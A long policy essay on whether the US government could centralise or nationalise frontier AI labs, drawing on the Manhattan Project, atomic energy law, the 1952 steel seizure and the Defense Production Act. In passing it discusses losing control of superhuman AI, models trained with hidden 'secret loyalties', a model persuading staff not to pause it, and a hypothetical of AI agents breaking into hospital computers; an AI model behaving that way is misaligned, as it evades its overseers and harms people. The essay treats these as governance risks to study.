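The Manhattan Project was an American programme with British and Canadian help. The army took charge in 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), only about 4% of this went on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the bombs. More than 80% went on Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants made the enriched uranium and plutonium. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944, mostly building and running those plants, and few of them knew what the plants were for.

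Private contractors employed most of these people. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. DuPont took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and gave up any patents, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. The government owned the plants, set the goal and was the only customer. An AI project organized this way might feel quite familiar to researchers. OpenAI or Anthropic could go on employing them under a government contract, while the government owned the models and decided what to train.

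The secrecy extended to most of the elected government. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money they approved was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about Hanford, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

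### The monopoly of 1946

After the war, many of the project's scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the plants and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five civilian members, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress supervised the commission.

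The Act made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant able to make it in quantity. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore they extracted.

Information about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret unless the commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because no official had to classify it first. In principle, a physicist working alone at home could write something that would be a crime to publish. The Act also banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and cancelled existing ones in return for compensation.

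Even then the government did not replace the contractors with civil servants. General Electric had taken over Hanford from DuPont, and Union Carbide and the University of California stayed on.

The law served two of the four aims, containment and public authority. Fair markets were hardly a concern, because nobody yet had a product to sell. The law worked well at keeping the technology from private owners, but much less well at keeping it from other governments. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, after Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos had passed on the design.

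### Why Congress let companies in

By the early 1950s the commission had a large stock of bombs but no commercial power station. Companies had little reason to invest in reactors because they could not own them, their fuel or the important patents. Meanwhile Britain was building a reactor to generate electricity, and the Soviet Union connected a small one to its grid in June 1954. President Eisenhower had offered in December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, which the 1946 Act largely prevented. His administration also preferred private electricity to public and wanted companies to pay some of the cost. Congress rewrote the law in August 1954.

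| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owns all of it | The government still owns it but lets licensed companies use it (private ownership followed a 1964 law) |
| Reactors | Only the commission may own those able to make bomb material in quantity | Companies may build, own and run them under licence |
| Patents | None on weapons or on making fissile material | Civilian inventions qualify, though the commission can make owners share important ones in the early years |
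| Information | Secret unless the commission releases it | The same rule, but companies with security clearance get access for civilian work |

Companies still hesitated, because insurers would not cover a large accident. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for any one accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. The commission also had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics thought the first job weakened the second. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. A government that owned the leading AI models would have the same conflict of interest, probably to a worse degree, because it would be inspecting its own models.

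### Who wants a single AI project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI systems to match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would soon follow. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies, and that officials would come to see it much as they had seen the atomic bomb. Faster, Please's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his project as a voluntary consortium of labs and cloud providers under government direction. Companies might join partly because they expect harsher treatment if they stay out, but this arrangement would still fall short of seizure.

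Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. Washington has much more say over the labs than it did when he wrote, but it gained that influence piecemeal, as the soft nationalisation thesis predicted, and the labs remain separate companies. Kalash also thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation of its 2024 report. Cowan, in *The Soldier's Servant*, lists the terms: multiyear contracts, money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which would put the programme's orders ahead of everyone else's. The proposal took its urgency from the Manhattan Project but left out government ownership, so the companies would keep their technology and presumably go on competing, with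 public money and first call on supplies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the commission had very little evidence that Beijing was racing for AGI.

Ackerman, writing from the left, objects to private ownership of a weapon of mass destruction. He criticizes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He says this means Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because criminal law and lawsuits would still apply below that threshold. But somebody has to decide how much risk a company may impose on the public before the state can stop it, and he is right that it looks bad for the company to write the first draft. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic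 researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and kept working there.

In his follow-up, Ackerman calls this "a sovereignty question" and would pay the owners nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, though the courts would certainly have to test whether it allows this. His argument has a gap, because he isn't sure whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests it may be both. If it is mostly fraud, the state would be confiscating debts and data centres. If the danger is real, nationalisation would give the technology to the national security agencies he already thinks the labs are too close to.

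Some of the better arguments for a single project, such as the risk that models will be stolen, don't depend on China or on the character of the owners. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep their models from a determined foreign state without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) noted that no AI company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

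Another argument is about the number of attempts. Suppose each project that builds a superhuman system has a 5% chance of losing control of it disastrously. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. The numbers are invented and the independence is doubtful, since labs learn from each other's mistakes and may share blind spots. A single project could also be more reckless than the average lab. But Hastings-Woodhouse emphasises that it could set one standard for when to stop, without worrying that a domestic rival with a laxer standard would overtake it.

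### The Genesis Mission

President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on it and use them to speed up research in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. That December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part.

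The resemblance lies mostly in the department's history. It is a successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, and its laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. But the order took nothing from the AI labs, gave the government no say over what they train and made none of their research secret. It also could not appropriate money, which only Congress can do. On the scale from reporting to full ownership, the Genesis Mission belongs with the public laboratories. The government could run it for decades without moving any closer to a single AI project.

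### Would one project slow the race?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what merging the labs would change. The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, and argues more firmly that no one should be sure of the answer.

Merging the labs would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps by less than expected. Regulation could slow that race too, and teams inside one project might compete with each other. Some competition also helps with safety, because it gives labs a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than those rivals.

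The effect on China is much harder to predict. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. Much of the American share is divided between competing companies. If four equal labs pooled their computers, the project would have four times the capacity of any one of them. At Epoch AI's eight-month halving rate, that is worth about 16 months of progress. This gain would come only once, and because labs use much of their capacity to serve customers, the project would get the full benefit only by cutting those customers off.

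A longer lead could make the world safer, because a country far ahead has time to stop and test. If the United States were 18 months ahead, it could spend a year on safety and still be ahead. Forethought takes this argument seriously but gives reasons why the lead might not grow. China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so faster. A large public project would also probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas. Thierer agrees in his R Street Institute paper, arguing that bureaucracies are good at preserving what exists and bad at discovery. The AI Now Institute, which shares few of his other views, also doubts that promoting national monopolies makes a nation competitive.

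The Hamiltonian Journal instead cites the example of 1940, when Roosevelt left the car factories with their owners and relied on a partnership with business to arm the country. The example is accurate but incomplete. Washington also paid for most of the new war plants, owned many of them, and started the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt seems to have chosen government ownership for things industry did not yet know how to make, and bought the rest from private companies.

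Forethought argues that a government that merges its labs to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down later, however big its lead. The history of the bomb supports this. Refugee scientists urged the United States to start work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the German effort had come to nothing. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work sped up, now with Japan as the target.

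Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence, and therefore responsibility, scientists have. Rotblat's case suggests that one resignation achieves little in an organisation of that size. AI researchers have more leverage, for the reasons jhallard gives, but they would lose some of it if a single project left them no competitor to join.

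### Sabotage and theft

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to a single project on military grounds. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state close to superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, so its rivals would try to stop it. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if those failed, they might attack power stations or the data centres themselves. The three call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that an American Manhattan Project would openly announce a bid for dominance and give China a clear target.

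States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes before. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the heavy-water equipment at Vemork, which supplied the German nuclear programme, and in 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. But the United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, though it had a monopoly on the bomb and some Americans called for preventive war.

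The argument doesn't apply only to government projects. If China feared an American superintelligence, it would hardly care that a private company owned it. Centralisation adds a clear signal of intent and perhaps leaves fewer sites to attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also question whether the deterrence would hold. It needs security tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet loose enough for rival states to observe and interfere with each other's work. These conditions may roughly hold while training takes many thousands of chips in known buildings, but that could easily change.

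Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. They compare a US national project with leaving AI to lightly regulated companies, and think both carry a high risk of losing control of AI. They think the national project carries a lower risk of misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but a higher risk of war and of a permanent bad regime. They would rather build the international means to halt frontier development. Forethought also opposes a single project, for partly different reasons, though it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, far lower than they do.

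The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for preventing theft. Los Alamos was a guarded site on an isolated plateau, and its residents' mail was censored, but the Soviet Union still got the design. Forethought expects a merged project to be harder to steal from than several labs, because it would have fewer systems to protect and the government's best security. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and a big enough project could have more staff and buildings to watch than the labs it replaced. The government could instead require strict security at two or three companies, or provide it. Forethought admits that it isn't expert on whether that would work. If it wouldn't, the argument for a single project is much stronger.

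### A government that needs fewer people

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power within the United States. Governments ordinarily depend on huge numbers of people, such as soldiers who follow orders and clerks who process paperwork, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. A court ruling binds a president largely because many of these people would stop cooperating with a president who ignored it.

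Capable AI could weaken that protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how. If AI systems can do the work of analysts, programmers, officials and eventually soldiers, a leader needs far fewer willing humans. A small group that controlled the systems' training and instructions could keep a government running even if most of the people who used to run it objected.

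With several labs, other people would have systems of similar ability. Rivals could examine a suspicious model and would have a reason to publicise what they found. With a single project, few outside experts could do this. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. Forethought also worries about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everybody's. A single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any of several labs could, since there is only one president.

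The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and Truman did not use it to escape Congress or the courts. To govern without consent, a leader would need to collect taxes, read citizens' messages and staff ministries. AI is useful for all of these tasks, unlike an atomic bomb, so Truman's example is less reassuring about AI than it sounds.

There are some good replies. Today's systems cannot replace an army, and a government that tried to rely on them would soon run into their mistakes. The head of a private lab with a large enough lead could attempt something similar, so the danger is not limited to the state. Several competing labs give little protection if they all sell the same government whatever it asks for. Forethought accepts that a carefully designed project might concentrate power only a little more than the alternative.

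The argument rests on a forecast about AI, but it doesn't assume that current officials are planning a coup. A single project would outlast the administration that created it, so its safeguards would have to constrain whoever controls it later.

### Could safeguards hold?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that a government project would need in order to be reasonably safe. She takes no position on whether to centralise.

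- Technical staff report to the leadership at set intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They also get a protected way to dissent.
- Anyone on the technical staff can pause a training run. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
- Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over training and permissions.
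- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rival projects and plans for crises, including theft of a model and an attempt to seize power from inside.
- Another group develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board decides how far the project may use AI to automate its own research.

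She borrows many of the details from older institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the two agencies that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, lets an employee with a safety objection take it to a three-person panel, ideally outside the employee's chain of command. American intelligence agencies have a system for urgent warnings that, in its first year, cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Toyota lets anyone on the production line stop it. In her AI version, the person who carries out a pause would have no contact with the model, in case the model had become persuasive enough to talk them out of pausing it.

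The board would vote at several checkpoints, for example before training starts and before staff use a new model for research. At each one the technical team would have to show with evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody yet knows how to make such a case for much more advanced models. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, which conflicts with its purpose of building those models first.

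The Atomic Energy Commission had weaker versions of some of these safeguards. In October 1949 its committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Three months later Truman ordered the work to proceed. He had the right to overrule his advisers, and perhaps he was correct to, but the experts could only advise, and that did not stop a president who thought he was in a race. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

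A board with binding powers would be a real improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the president order an immediate halt to training but leave the board to decide whether to go ahead, and that division seems right. Most of her safeguards, though, protect against a model that escapes control or leaders who don't hear bad news. They do much less to stop leaders who hear it and ignore the rules. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and says it hasn't seen a good enough answer.

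Part of an answer might be to keep some real capability outside the project. Inspectors who answered to Congress or the courts could have their own models and computers, and the right to examine the project's systems for hidden loyalties. But the more capable those inspectors were, the less the arrangement would be a single project.

### Sharing a project with allies

Several proposals would divide control between governments. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Countries would join partly to get advanced chips. He thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American one, though he admits that building the institutions could take decades.

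In 1943 Britain merged its bomb research into the American effort, under an agreement that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Most of Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from nearly all American nuclear information. Britain built its own bomb by 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Allies thinking of joining an American AI project would want a treaty whose terms Congress knew.

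America's allies also have a recent reason for caution. In 2026, Washington used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, although its concern was cybersecurity at home. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, says that officials barely considered the effect on allies. He still thinks the best outcome is for allies to make themselves useful enough to the American AI industry to be worth keeping. He argues that if this fails and the frontier matters as much as it seems to, they will need their own frontier project, whatever it costs.

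Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", capable countries outside the United States and China, pool their computers, researchers and data, and think these countries could afford a joint AI project. They projected that by 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, which is a lot for one middle-sized country but not for ten. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China.

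That number makes the plan look stronger than it is, since many of those researchers already work for American labs and would have to come back. Abecassis and colleagues cite two precedents, CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has no customers, and Airbus, which took about 30 years to catch up with Boeing. An AI project could fall behind in a year while governments argue over where to put the data centre. Their case is stronger on access than on competition. Cheap followers may keep prices down, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but that doesn't help a country if a foreign government can order its supplier to cut it off.

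The most ambitious version of a single project would include nearly every country. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) revives the idea for AI. In one note, Forethought drafts a treaty in plain English and tentatively finds an international project both feasible and desirable, though it describes the work as unfinished. It is more positive about this than about a single Western project, presumably because several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse an international one.

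### Uranium and model weights

*Faster, Please* argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually obscure more than they explain. Some are useful, but the 1946 monopoly depended on facts about the bomb that mostly don't hold for AI.

The commission could control the bomb by controlling the material needed to make it. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, all of which had to be made at Hanford. If someone stole plutonium, the records would show that some was missing. But someone who steals a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, leaves the original in place and can copy the file any number of times. Even uranium was a weaker barrier than Groves believed. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he expected it to run short of good ore, but it found enough.

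Advanced chips are a better match for uranium. They are physical, expensive and hard to make, and running a stolen model for millions of people still takes many chips. Belfield notes that the sensitive nuclear goods under international export rules each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A state could probably track large collections of chips more easily than it tracks nuclear equipment.

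However, the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot fall much because physics sets a lower limit. If the number of chips keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 64,000 today will take about 1,000 in four years. A monopoly on chips could therefore hold back the newest capabilities for a while, but older ones, including some that are already dangerous, would gradually become available outside it.

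Secrecy would also come late for AI, because researchers have been publishing their methods for decades and open-weight models are on computers all over the world. In 1946, nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for one of three allied governments. A "born secret" rule could cover new AI discoveries, but the government would have to start by telling thousands of people to stop discussing their own field.

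The government was the atomic bomb's only buyer, but governments are small customers for AI. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reports that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Even the full amount would be little more than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. A state monopoly would have to either drop ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, which would destroy most of the industry's value, or keep them and have a government agency handle people's medical questions, business plans and private letters.

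Private investment also came first in AI, whereas in 1946 Congress mostly nationalised property that the government had already paid for. According to Abecassis and colleagues, American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, eight to nine times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

A government that only wants reliable access to the technology may not need a monopoly. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a state can get dependable control by running open-weight models itself, because no supplier can then withdraw them or restrict their use. He exaggerates how close those models are to the frontier, but a model a few months behind would be good enough for many government jobs. However, running open-weight models does not prevent anyone else from having the same capability.

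The 1954 arrangement may be a better model for AI than the monopoly it replaced. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the first and largest stage of training, and safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell the results. Nuclear power worked in a similar way for a decade after 1954, when the government owned the fuel and companies ran the reactors under licence. But the companies accounted for that fuel by weight and could not make more of it from a sample. An AI company with a copy of a model's weights could leak them or have them stolen. To prevent that, the companies would probably have to run the models on computers that the project controlled, and the project could then cut off any company at any time.

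## The steel seizure of 1952 and the law on taking over an AI company

Congress passed laws for the railway takeover of 1917 and the atomic monopoly of 1946. President Truman had no such law when he took over most of the American steel industry in April 1952, and the Supreme Court made him give it back eight weeks later. Because of that ruling, a president probably can't nationalise an AI lab by executive order. Congress could still do so by law, and the president already has several lesser powers over the labs.

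### Truman and the steel mills

American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, and the government was controlling wages and prices to limit inflation. The steelworkers' contract ran out at the end of 1951. Their union postponed a strike while a federal board studied the dispute, and in March the board recommended raises and benefits worth about 26 cents an hour. In return, the steel companies wanted to raise prices by about $12 a ton. Truman's officials thought this was far too much, and the union called a strike for 9 April.

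On the evening of 8 April Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills. Truman said that nearly all weapons depended on steel and that a stoppage would endanger the troops. He could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but the union had already voluntarily waited 99 days, and he mostly blamed the companies. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills for the government. The union called off the strike.

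Truman claimed that the Constitution itself gave him this power, as chief executive and commander-in-chief. Two statutes allowed seizures, one of them the Defense Production Act (DPA), but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions in either. Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president had in effect made a law, which only Congress may do. He called Congress's power to adopt such a policy "beyond question". Each of the six justices in the majority wrote a separate opinion, and their reasoning differed. Justice Tom Clark thought a president might act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it. The three dissenters thought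 a president could keep defence production going until Congress decided what to do.

Truman returned the mills the same day. The strike resumed, lasted 53 days and ended with a wage compromise and a price increase of $5.20 a ton. Truman obeyed the Court even though he believed a war was at stake, which counts against jhallard's assumption that a government with enough at stake will find a way round the legal obstacles to controlling a lab.

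### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject.

1. Congress has authorised the action, so the president's power is at its greatest. Under the DPA, for example, the president could order a cloud company to serve the Pentagon before its other customers.
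2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on how urgent the situation is. Suppose a lab's agents break into hospital computers and the president orders the lab to keep the model offline for a week. If no statute covered the order, a court might well let it stand for that week and be much less patient after a year.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress, expressed or implied, and has only whatever power the Constitution gives the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure here. An executive order seizing OpenAI would probably belong here too.

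The DPA of 1950 originally let the president requisition property for defence, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. This is one reason to put OpenAI in the third category, and it is a serious problem for Ackerman's plan to expropriate the labs under the Act.

That leaves four main lawful routes to a lab, which reach different parts of it.

| Route | Computers | Contracts | Model weights | Future work |
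|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress, with compensation | Can take them | Can take the company along with its contracts | Can take them | Can own the results but cannot force staff to produce them |
| DPA priorities and allocations | Can reserve capacity | Can put government orders first, except in contracts of employment | Can probably require access to a model already on sale, but not ownership | Disputed |
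| Emergency economic powers | Can block some foreign deals | Can block those with a foreign interest | Might restrict some transfers abroad | Cannot direct it |
| Negotiated purchase | Whatever the owner sells | Whatever the parties agree to transfer | Whatever the owner sells or licenses | Whatever the lab and its staff agree to do |

### An act of Congress

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts have interpreted public use broadly, and national defence would easily qualify. Congress could take a lab's shares, or only its data centres and models. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so the government would presumably have to pay for model weights and unpublished training methods. Paying the owners nothing, as Ackerman wants, would require a constitutional amendment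 or a major change in how the courts read the clause.

A law that named a single lab might also violate the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Full payment would make the law look less like a punishment, and a law covering every lab above some threshold would be safer.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also have to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. According to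 Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, companies that did not comply with the testing programme would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The last action listed there is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the same phrase about nationalisation. The Cairo Review interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal sponsors defend planning for extreme cases as a strength of their bill. But their bill would not let anyone seize a lab. It might even make a seizure by executive order harder to defend, because Congress would have asked for a list of options and kept the choice for itself.

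### What would Anthropic cost?

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic now has a public share price, which gives a starting point for valuing the company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms the November listing, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate what the government would owe.

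| Price per share | Value of shares outstanding | Value including employees' options and unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | About $1.5 trillion | About $2 trillion |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the cost of a complete takeover, though the government could deduct what employees would have paid to exercise their options. A $1.5 trillion purchase would equal about a fifth of annual federal spending. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, the interest would be about $68 billion a year, roughly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

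Shareholders would probably ask for more than the market price, since buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium. The company would still owe suppliers for the computing power it has promised to buy, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Investors already account for those debts when they price the shares, so the government would have to pay for the shares and also meet the commitments.

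Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might pay much less. His example is an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost only $102 million and still give the government control. Buying a majority of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the government control, because the founders' special share outvotes all of them and the trust elects most of the board. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries any right to profits or assets.

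Porcaro therefore imagines the government taking only the two controlling shares. He thinks a court would award some compensation for them, but perhaps far less than the value of the whole company. Other shareholders might struggle to claim any, because they would keep their shares and the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

This plan is clever but legally risky, as Porcaro partly concedes. Courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost rather than what the taker gained. The founders would lose control of a company worth over a trillion dollars, and it is hard to believe that a judge would award them only a token sum for it. If the other shares fell by 30%, their owners would lose $330 billion at the offer price, and they would certainly argue that the government had taken that too.

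A government could also lower the price before buying. Courts generally try to ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself, but that fall may be hard to separate from the effects of earlier regulation. Anthropic's prospectus gives examples of how much official action can hurt the company. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, they include the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk and temporary export restrictions that led it to disable two models for all customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a further warning about "disproportionate regulatory action". Porcaro thinks the prospectus may nevertheless omit the risk of the government seizing control of the company.

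### What the Defense Production Act can order

The first part of the DPA gives the president two main powers. Under the priority power, the government can require a company to accept its order and fill it before others. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips and has rented all of them to labs. A priority order for 40,000 would leave the labs with 60,000. The government would pay for the computing time, and the Act would protect the provider from having to pay the labs damages. The broader allocation power lets the president decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. To control a civilian market, though, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence.

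Both powers suit computers well. jhallard expects the state could move existing data-centre capacity to another user within weeks, while redirecting new chip orders would take months or years. A lab that lost its rented capacity might get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer sued over its valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the customer nothing.

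The powers suit models less well. If a lab sells access to a model, the government could probably require access ahead of other customers. But the labs generally don't sell the weights of their best models, and the Act doesn't change who owns the company. Its priority power also expressly excludes employment contracts.

The main dispute is whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to make something it does not offer. The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a version of its model without certain safeguards is a new product, and that its usage limits are among its regular terms.

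The government could reasonably point out that the Act itself covers anyone the president finds "capable" of filling the order, and that officials could rewrite the regulations. During the Vietnam War the government used the Act to have chemical companies make the herbicide Agent Orange to a formula set by the military. In 2020 President Trump invoked it to have General Motors make ventilators, which were not its usual product. But GM was already preparing to make them, and no court had to decide whether he could have forced an unwilling company.

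The answer may depend on which safeguard the government wants to remove. If it is only a sentence in the contract, removing it leaves the product unchanged, and the government's case is fairly good. If it is a separate filter that checks requests, the lab can turn it off, though it may argue that it has never offered the model without one. The hardest case is a model whose refusals come from its training. jhallard imagines a lab telling the Pentagon that the product it wants does not exist and that nobody can specify it precisely, because researchers don't fully understand how a model's intelligence relates to its alignment (how closely it follows the aims its makers intend). Compelling the lab to retrain the model looks much more like ordering research than requiring it to serve one customer first.

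The companies that made Agent Orange also paid to settle with veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the manufacturers. An AI lab ordered to remove a safeguard would have good reason to demand a written promise of reimbursement first.

### Can the government order a model to change?

A lab could also object that the order violates its right to free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they disagree with. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites with messages she opposed. A year later it treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show as expression. A lab likewise chooses what its model should say about politics, violence and other subjects. An order to train the model to answer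 differently might therefore make the company express views it rejects.

The free-speech objection has gaps. Computer code can be speech, but it also does things, and governments may regulate what it does. A model that finds weaknesses in a power grid is more like a tool than a newspaper. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has asked whether a company's choices remain its own expression when it leaves them to AI.

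The closest precedent, a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, was never resolved in court. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple argued that the order compelled speech and that the law did not allow it. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

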